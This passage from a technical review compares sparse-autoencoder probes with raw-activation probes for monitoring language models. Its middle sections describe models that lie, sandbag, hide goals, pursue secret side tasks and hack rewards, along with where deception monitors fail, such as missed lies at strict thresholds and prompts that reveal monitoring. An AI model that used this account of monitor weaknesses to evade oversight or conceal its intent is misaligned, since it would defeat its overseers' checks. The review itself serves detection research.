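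Gallifant and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of a dataset and tests on the rest, so the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. In 2026, Fomin obtained a comparable score on jailbreaks this way, but latents did worse than raw activations in his harder test on datasets left out of training.

### Monitoring GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 study, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, makes a more practical case for latents. Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing used activations from a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. They had 2,610 expert-labelled passages for the first two tasks and about 10,000 examples for each of the others. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing.

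The SAE had about 512,000 latents. Its training data was 136 billion tokens of ordinary text followed by 7.7 billion tokens of conversation, none of it chosen for these tasks. The SAE probe took each latent's maximum activation over the text and kept the 1,000 latents that best separated the classes. The baseline was a linear probe on the last token. The third method was prompted probing, which David and Fomin later used. Here, the prompt was a question placed after the text, such as whether the text contains violence.

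The SAE probes generally beat the plain linear probes, and with plenty of labels they did about as well as prompted probes. With few labels, prompted probes were usually best. Film reviews were an exception, because taking the maximum over tokens did worse there than using the last token when labels were scarce. The model apparently gathers a review's sentiment at the end, so the other tokens mostly add noise. For harassment, a classifier on just 10 latents was competitive when trained on all the labels.

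Some of the differences are hard to measure with so little data. The harassment test contains 149 positive passages and 373 negative ones, so an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018. Comparing two methods on the same passages is somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.01 would still be weak evidence that one method is better.

Tillman and Mossing tested classifiers for harassment and violence on unfamiliar data under two shifts, from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations. Among classifiers that did equally well on familiar data, the SAE probe generalised worse than the plain probe in two of the four cases. Prompted probing did at least as well as the plain probe in all four.

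They recommend a method according to what someone can afford:

| Resources | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Enough compute to run the model again on each text, but few labels | Ask the model directly, or use a prompted probe |
| Enough compute to run the model again, and many labels | Prompted probe |
| Little compute during monitoring, but enough to train an SAE beforehand, and many labels | SAE probe with the maximum over tokens |
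| Little compute at either stage | Plain linear probe, with as many labels as possible |

The third row is the recommendation in favour of SAEs, but the researchers never tested it against an attention-pooled probe. For raw activations, they tried the mean and the maximum, and neither beat the last token. An attention-pooled probe would also add very little compute during monitoring and would not need an SAE. Until somebody runs that comparison on these tasks, the evidence for using information from many tokens is stronger than the evidence for using latents to do so.

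Tillman and Mossing suspect that prompting and taking the maximum over latents serve the same purpose. A question leads the model to gather the relevant information at the end of the text, while the maximum collects it from wherever it appeared. Combining the two did not substantially improve results, as expected if they are right. In 2026, however, David and Fomin found that a short classification instruction also improved probes that already pooled over tokens, so the instruction must contribute something that pooling alone does not. It raised AUROC in 110 of 120 combinations of model, pooling method and instruction. The average gain for attention-pooled probes was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

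If a model were trying to hide misbehaviour, the question used in prompted probing could reveal to it that it was being monitored. SAE probes and ordinary probes avoid this possible weakness because they read only the activations from the model's normal work.

### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

The strongest result from a working product comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025), which describes a detector of personal data in messages that customers send to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The classifier labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these, so that Rakuten can remove the private parts. Pooling cannot explain the result, because the classifier labels individual tokens and so has no pooling step.

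The messages are in English and Japanese. The team could not train on customers' data because of privacy rules, so it trained the classifiers on text written by a language model and tested them on real messages. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B processes each message alongside the main model, and the classifiers use the copy's layer 12 activations, either directly or through an SAE with 32,768 latents.

Probes on SAE latents had the highest recall of all the probes on real messages. Their performance also dropped much less than that of probes on raw activations when the test data changed from synthetic text to real messages. Attention probes on raw activations came closer to the SAE probes but still did worse after extensive tuning. DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better when finding at least half of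 an item was enough.

The team tried logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees on each kind of input. The best were a random forest for latents and XGBoost for raw activations, so neither classifier in the final comparison was linear. A decision tree usually tests one number at a time, such as whether latent 500 is above 2. This suits latents better than the entries of a raw activation, for the same reason the maximum does. But logistic regression was also tried on raw activations, so the use of trees can't fully explain why latents did better.

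Goodfire found one clear exception in tests on synthetic text, where classifiers built on latents did better on Japanese and on the mixture of languages but not on English alone. With deliberately mislabelled training data, they generally did better even in English, unlike in the 113-dataset study. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier work: a larger shift between training and test data, classification of single tokens, the use of Japanese, and a smaller dictionary that splits features less. Its experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. Language alone does not seem to fully explain the results, since OpenAI's SAE probes generalised poorly from English to other languages.

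The same write-up also reports figures that concern probes in general. The SAE probe had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the team asked the same Llama model to find the personal data itself. The probe also cost 10 to 500 times less than larger models with similar accuracy. A probe on raw activations has most of that cost advantage too.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. Rakuten is its customer, and Goodfire's website presents the project as evidence that its methods can solve business problems. Other researchers cannot repeat the test because the real messages are private. But in a February 2026 interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said that probes on raw activations had beaten SAE probes in many cases, including detecting hallucinations and harmful intent. Deng, an author of the Rakuten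 write-up, attributed much of the success with Rakuten to noisy data, and said that latents had shown no such advantage where the company had good datasets.

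## Detecting deception and reward hacking

Deception is harder to label than Rakuten's data, where anyone can check whether a token is part of a phone number. Whether a model is lying depends on what it believes and is trying to achieve, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore mostly train deception detectors on lies they have instructed or staged. These detectors often fail on other kinds of lies, whether they use raw activations or SAE latents.

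### What counts as a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Simpler behaviour can look the same. An opossum plays dead by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, a researcher has to change the information the model has about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

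Roleplay makes it harder to label answers as honest or deceptive. In one prompt from MASK, a public honesty test, the model plays a guard at a secret facility under the White House. Nobody else knows about a recent incident there, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but wrote it as a scene that described its own rigid posture. MASK counts the answer as dishonest, although Gemini may have been writing fiction on request.

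A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often take a model's answer in a neutral setting as its belief and count any contradiction elsewhere as a lie. But when Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Some researchers avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model makes but believes to be false. These are easier to produce, but labeling them still depends on what the model believes. Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies told by open models, includes multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. If a model answers correctly in a neutral setting but wrongly when the user seems to be planning harm, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie. In an early version of this test,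 Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, so these answers hardly count as deception.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, checked the labels on these questions with a model that does not refuse harmful requests. It disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on supposedly honest answers. The earlier formula for noisy labels can be extended to show how much this matters. If a fraction $a$ of the "lies" are really honest and a fraction $b$ of the "honest" answers are really lies, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will have a measured AUROC of

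$$A_{\text{noisy}}=\frac{1}{2}+(1-a-b)\left(A-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 0.765. The model that checked the labels also makes mistakes, so the limit is probably higher.

### Apollo Research's probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a probe that much later work builds on. The training data pair simple factual statements with a system prompt that asks for either honesty or dishonesty. The model's reply is the same in both cases, and a logistic regression is trained on the activations to classify which prompt the model received.

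The probe's training data leaves out the end of each statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains that the data includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the probe can't succeed by recognising false sentences. The label therefore indicates which instruction the model was given, not whether it lied.

Apollo tested the probe on more realistic scenarios. In some, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. In others, it plays a stock trader who has used inside information and must report on the trade or answer a direct question about it. In another test, the model is told to do badly on some tasks on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used four of these datasets with labels from GPT-4o, and removed the 766 of the 1,995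 responses (38%) that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous.

Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. Apollo described averaging the probe's scores over each reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, recall on the roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

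The mistake matters because long replies contribute more tokens. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 500 tokens each, with scores near zero, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring 5. The two short replies are 2% of the total, so the correct threshold is about 5. But they contribute only 0.02% of the tokens, so they hardly affect the threshold in the code. Something like this may have happened here, since the corrected threshold must have been higher.

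A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a low false-alarm rate, even when the threshold is right. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe on records of Gemini agents that had falsified something. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The normal approximation used earlier for rare harmful prompts predicts about 79% and 71%. The AUROC and recall figures may be based on different negative examples, but the gap suggests that the approximation can be far too optimistic. The activations came from a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the records, so the probe could not have measured Gemini's own beliefs.

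In all these tests, the models lied because of a prompt or pressure in the situation. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version uses feminine word forms when it translates a user's message into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning mentions the gender, which is evidence that it knows it.

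On these models, the Apollo probe's median AUROC fell to 0.75, from 0.91 on prompted lies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy fell further mainly because of the strict threshold. Under the same normal approximation, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 9% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The probe's scores still partly distinguished lies from honest answers, but not well enough for a usable alarm.

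A probe trained on the model's answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model reading the written reasoning reached 0.82, though the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Uneven results make probes hard to trust in practice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), deception probes gave clearly raised scores on a sandbagging model called Cedar but failed on another called Oak. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to base their predictions on them, even for Cedar.

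### Activations and latents on four kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared raw activations with SAE latents as inputs to the same probes. They used layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench:

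- **Denied knowledge:** the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.
- **Harmful choice:** the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context.
- **Secret gender:** the model denies knowing the user's gender.
- **False identity:** the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.

Each cell gives the AUROC for raw activations, then for latents.

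| Probe | Denied knowledge | Harmful choice | Secret gender | False identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Quadratic classifier | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.66 |
| Two directions, for truth and negation | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.63 |
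| Repeated removal of linear directions | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Follow-up probe trained on the test dataset | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

The first five probes average at chance, with 0.50 on activations and 0.49 on latents. These scores are weak evidence about which representation is better, because detectors that fail will score alike whatever their inputs contain. The last row gives a more useful comparison because its probes, trained on one half of each test dataset and tested on the other, averaged 0.77 with either input. The SAE therefore seems to keep most of the information that separates these lies from honest answers.

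There is little evidence for Moustafa and colleagues' suggestion that latents may help in the two harm-pressure tests, harmful choice and denied knowledge. Latents raised AUROC by 0.01 for two probes on harmful choice and lowered it for every probe on denied knowledge. The quadratic classifier's recall on denied knowledge rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it was flagging more answers of both kinds without separating them better. The disputed labels on the hazardous questions are another reason to ignore differences of 0.01.

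Several AUROCs on denied knowledge are well below 0.5, meaning those probes usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. On Mistral-Small-24B, the five transferred probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Reversing such a probe's scores would give a good detector, but a user would need labelled examples to know that the scores were backwards.

The choice of model may also have hurt both inputs. The secret-gender lies came from models fine-tuned to know the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues' survey of such models lists four for Liars' Bench, and none is Gemma 2. If Gemma 2 was reading answers written by another model, its activations would contain no hidden belief about gender. This would fit the last row, where the secret-gender score is 0.77, compared with 1.00 on Mistral, one of the four.

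The study is also limited because it used one SAE at one layer and averaged over all the tokens of a reply, although earlier tests suggest that taking the maximum often works better for latents. The results are reasonable evidence that latents don't solve the problem of unfamiliar lies, but weak evidence that the two inputs are equally good.

### Which directions carry over to new lies

The original argument for using sparse probes on unfamiliar data was that a probe limited to a few meaningful directions would be less able to rely on spurious cues. Yoo and Skapars tested this on deception, using principal components instead of SAE latents. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, and computing them requires neither labels nor an SAE.

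One study trained probes on roleplaying scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider-trading and sandbagging scenarios. To choose components without test data, it had GPT-5-mini read the examples at the two extremes of each of the first 100 components and rate how likely the contrast was to help detect deception elsewhere. It kept the 19 components that got the top score in both of two runs. For comparison, it also searched for the best components using labels from the test scenarios.

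| Probe | Reporting an insider trade | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on roleplay, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplay, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on roleplay, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test scenario, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The results partly support the idea. A few directions can be enough for transfer. Descriptions recovered most of the possible gain on insider trading but only a quarter of it on sandbagging. On direct questions about the insider trade, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

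It is less clear that the descriptions picked out the right components. Five components appeared in the best sets for more than one scenario, and three of them had the top rating. If the 19 top ratings had been assigned at random among the 100 components, three or more of these five would have been top-rated about one time in 20.

Yoo and Skapars used an SAE only in a side check, where they measured how closely each component aligns with the decoder directions of individual latents. The alignment weakens further down the list of components. The ordinary probe relied mostly on components near the top, with a median position of 8. The components that transferred had median positions of 62, 71 and 46 on the three scenarios, close to what a random choice would give. So the directions the probe relied on tend to resemble single latents more closely than the directions that transfer do. This is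 weak evidence against finding a transferable deception detector in one latent, though a combination of latents could still represent a direction that transfers.

### Latents with a deception label

A person could instead search an SAE's automatic labels for "deception" and use a latent that matches. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tried this on a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and can win by lying about its role. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

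Gemma Scope latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. Turning more than 100 deception-related latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying about which faction it belonged to, but turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

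A plausible explanation is that such a latent represents deception as a topic. Its label summarises the texts that activate it, many of which may describe betrayals or discuss misinformation. A player who says "I am a Liberal" isn't talking about deception. The label of the "living room" latent was similarly misleading.

The labels failed here, but that doesn't show that a trained SAE probe would fail. A k-sparse probe can use any latents that separate lies from honest answers, whatever their labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues trained neither a k-sparse probe nor a dense probe on the game.

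In a second experiment, the researchers ranked latents by the difference in average activation between responses that carried out an insider trade and responses that refused. The selected latents clearly separated the two groups in plots. But their labels concern securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code, so the latents may detect whether a response places a trade. Placing an illegal trade also differs from lying about it. With only 149 prompts and about 65,000 latents to choose from, some separation would appear by chance, and the researchers did not test the selected latents on new prompts. They describe all their findings as preliminary.

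### More varied training data

The strongest deception probes so far were trained on a larger and more varied dataset. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, about half of which contain a knowing falsehood. In nearly all of them, the conversation shows that the statement is false, for example because the model misreports the result of a tool it just used. Labeling these conversations therefore doesn't require guessing what the model believes. With Claude Fable 5 as the judge, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

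Researchers tested the probes on agents that were given an ordinary task and told to pursue a hidden side task as well. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In SHADE-Arena, one of two sets of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model reading the agent's actions without its reasoning. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, where the percentage of harmful steps caught was 25 to 28 points higher for the best probe than for a monitor based on Kimi K3, although the researchers set every method's threshold on the test data.

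All four probe designs read raw activations rather than SAE latents. On most of the larger models, averaging simple linear probes from several layers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes that combine many tokens and layers. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the more complex ones scored 0.98. Scores were still rising at the full training set size, so more data would probably help.

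The probes also transferred to lies that a reader can't detect from the conversation. On eight models trained to hide a goal, including seven from Cooney and colleagues, the most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. But the probabilities each model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had answered truthfully worked about as well without a probe, at 0.913.

One of the eight models shows that the labels are still uncertain. It steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. If it does, the probe is right and those denials are wrongly labelled as lies. Otherwise, the probe misses nearly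 all of them.

### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a faulty test. Reward hacking can be easier to label than deception because the cheating may be visible in the model's actions, but the choice of label still affects what a detector learns.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a reward-hacking detector on SAE latents. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to tell which version had produced an activation. Because the classifier might detect the fine-tuning but not individual hacks, they compared its outputs with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. On held-out versions fine-tuned on a mixture of both kinds of data,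 F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

The study doesn't show that latents helped, because it has no classifier on raw activations for comparison. The method also applies principal component analysis to the latents before classification, which mixes them together again and loses much of the benefit of separate, interpretable features.

Goodfire used supervised probes to detect reward hacking, although it had favoured sparse autoencoder latents for Rakuten. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a difference-in-means direction obtained from simple synthetic code examples. It reports that probes for this signal work well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when they read the written reasoning. It also argues that probes can run in real time, whereas using a second language model to judge every output would be too slow and expensive.

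One study found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks. Those rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking, which seems to include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a solution from memory. False alarms are a much smaller problem when half of all runs contain a hack than when the target is rare, as with harmful prompts.

To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Researchers interpret SAE latents the same way, so a direction learned from labels can be just as interpretable. It also carries the same risk as the "deception" latents, since it responds to texts about cheating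 but may not respond to a model that is cheating. The probes' success on actual hacks is better evidence that it does.

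## Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Researchers can use probe directions and SAE latents both to detect a concept and to steer a model's output towards it. In AxBench, released in January 2025, Wu and colleagues tested both uses on the same 500 concepts. SAE latents did worse than difference-in-means at both. On average, telling the model what to write about steered it better than any of the tested changes to its activations.

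### Concepts, examples and the steering score

Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept. They tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each.

This choice of concepts should favour SAEs, because every concept has a latent with exactly that description. Someone who starts from a concept of their own has to search for a matching latent and may not find one.

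In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction and work the concept into its answer, though the two are usually unrelated. In one example from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which builds on the benchmark, the instruction is to name some of the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling and casinos.

GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether the concept appears ($C$), whether the answer relates to the instruction ($I$), and whether it is fluent ($F$). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

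$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give $3/(1+0.5+0.5)=1.5$. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a fluent list of noble houses that never mentions gambling scores zero, as does an answer that repeats "casino" forty times. A low average therefore may not reflect a typical answer. For example, an average of 0.165 could come from 11% of answers scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring zero.

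The table gives averages over both models and all four layers. LoRA is a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. Wu and colleagues introduced the ReFT-r1 method with the benchmark.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
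| Latent picked by automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent picked with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

### Detection

The latent chosen by its automatic label did far worse than the supervised methods. Choosing the latent with the training examples instead closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means ($(0.917-0.695)/(0.942-0.695)\approx0.90$). So the SAE usually had a latent that could detect the concept, but it often wasn't the one with the matching label.

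The latents' low score of 0.695 partly reflects how loosely their labels fit. Each concept is the label of a particular latent, based on texts where that latent is active. A language model then wrote the test texts from the label alone. If a latent for one kind of legal phrase has the label "legal language", the test will contain all sorts of legal language and the latent will miss most of it. A user who picks latents by label has the same problem whether the latent or the label is at fault.

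The word-count classifier scored 0.914, almost the same as the best latent and only 0.028 below difference-in-means. That suggests the task is easy. A model told to write about gambling will use words like "bet" and "jackpot", which are enough for a classifier to identify the topic. Most of the scores between 0.91 and 0.94 are therefore weak evidence about which method would detect something subtle, such as the harmful intent or deception in the earlier tests. The SAE's score of 0.695 is more informative, because scoring 0.22 below word counting on an easy task shows a real weakness in the method.

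### Steering

Prompting scored highest, and its lead grew with model size. It averaged about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while LoRA fell from 0.64 to 0.59. This is perhaps unsurprising, since developers train chat models to follow instructions and larger models follow them better.

Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the SAE on each concept, counting a tie as half a win. The win rates were about 82% for ReFT-r1, 59% for difference-in-means and 43% for the linear probe. Difference-in-means is better than the SAE latents on average, but not reliably.

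Labelled data substantially improved detection with the latents but did not improve steering. The latents that detected best steered slightly worse than the ones picked by label. The mismatch was even larger for the linear probe, which was nearly the best in the table at detection and the worst at steering.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

A probe's weights have to cancel whatever else is in the activation, and that is the wrong thing to add when steering. A small example shows how wrong it can be. Let $c$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and let $u$ be some unrelated quantity with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose two entries of the activation are

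$$x_1=c+u,\qquad x_2=0.1u$$

Then $x_1-10x_2=c$, so a probe with weights 1 and −10 detects the concept perfectly. But steering with this probe to raise $x_1$ by 1, as the concept does, also lowers $x_2$ by 10. Since $x_2$ is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of only 0.3, this shifts it by 33 standard deviations, and the model will probably produce nonsense.

Difference-in-means finds the direction $(1,0)$, which is exactly the change the concept makes. It detects the concept poorly here, with an AUROC of 0.59, because the interference from $u$ is much larger than the concept's effect. In AxBench, difference-in-means and the probe detected concepts equally well, so the interference can't have been this large, but difference-in-means still steered more than twice as well.

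Even so, it scored only 0.239. Its direction captures how activations differ when a text contains the concept, along with any other differences between the two sets of examples. The method computes this direction without testing how adding it affects what the model writes.

ReFT-r1 does check. It learns one direction $w$ and uses it for both jobs. For detection, the reading at token $t$ is $\max(0,\,w\cdot x_t)$, much like an SAE latent. During training, the model processes an instruction and an answer that contains the concept, and the method changes every activation to

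$$x_t+m\,w$$

where $m$ is the average of the $k$ largest readings in the text. Training adjusts $w$ to make the answer more probable under this change, with a penalty on readings outside the top $k$. So $w$ has to give high readings on text about the concept, or $m$ will be too small to have any effect, and adding it has to make the model more likely to write such text. The price is that every training step has to run through the language model, whereas a probe needs only stored activations.

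### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

SAE researchers objected that the benchmark had picked the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to the input from latents that affect the output. In one example, a latent at layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". Another latent, at layer 22, is not active on words about hair, but turning it up produced text about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess".

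Choosing latents by the texts that activate them would favor input latents. In a sample of 100 latents from each layer of both Gemma models, input latents were mostly in the early layers and output latents in the late ones. Few latents were both. This fits AxBench's finding that choosing latents that detect concepts better did not improve steering.

To find the second kind, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most, by passing the direction straight to the model's final output step. They then turn the latent up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and look at the token from the list that now ranks highest. If it has rank $r$ among $V$ tokens and probability $p$, its support is

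$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The latent's output score is the support with the latent turned up, minus the support without. The calculation needs no labelled examples of the concept. On AxBench's concepts with Gemma-2-9B, the researchers dropped latents whose output score fell below a threshold:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
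| All latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, comparing the last filtered row with AxBench's own figures. Compared with their unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Much of the gain over AxBench's figures, and most of it at layer 31, was already present in that rerun.

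Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting point. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench used GPT-4o-mini. Their way of averaging also matters. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages, while Arad and colleagues first average each of the three ratings over five answers. For example, two answers to the same concept might have ratings of 0, 2 and 2 and of 2, 0 and 2. AxBench scores both answers zero, so their average is zero. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, even though each answer failed on one rating. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises scores most for a method whose answers fail in different ways.

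The researchers copied the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 from AxBench instead of rerunning them, so those scores had no such help. The finding that latents beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is therefore not a like-for-like result. (They also write that latents reach 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. That is their share of LoRA's score. It is 87% of ReFT-r1's, which is higher.)

Filtering also removes concepts from the test. If half the latents fail the filter, a score of 0.47 on the rest becomes 0.235 for someone who needs every concept, because the removed concepts count as zero. The improvement from filtering at layer 20 is large enough that I expect some of it to remain under a stricter test, but the filter works best for users who can choose which concepts to steer towards.

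### Readable latents are not always useful ones

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three small models to test whether SAEs with latents that are easier to describe also steer better. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's score on 100 latents from each SAE.

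The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so for two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was clearest in the sparsest SAEs and absent in the least sparse. Since each SAE had its own set of concepts, differences in concept difficulty probably add noise, and the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

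Wang and colleagues then propose another way to pick latents. They turn a latent up and measure the change in the model's confidence, which in their preferred version is

$$\Delta C=-\log p_{\text{after}}+\log p_{\text{before}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the most likely next token. If the latent raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is about −1.1. They look for latents with large changes in either direction. The average steering scores were:

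| Latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that number is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. The new method's scores are between 13% and 41% higher than those with the output score. It did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, but with Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.143, compared with 0.389 for the output score.

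The selection procedure tries several groups of latents for each SAE and keeps the group that steers best, so some of the gain may be luck. After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Confidence ignores which token becomes more likely, so it can show that a latent has a strong effect but not that the effect matches the label. The steering score has to measure that match. The averages in the table are well below ReFT-r1's 0.543, although one SAE design, BatchTopK, came close on Gemma-2-2B with 0.516.

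### Stack Exchange tags as labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tried using labels from Stack Exchange instead, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for the latents and tags that matched best.

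The matching score is a version of F1 that treats each tag as if it appeared on only one post in 1,000. With recall $R$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, it is

$$\frac{2R}{2R+999f+(1-R)}$$

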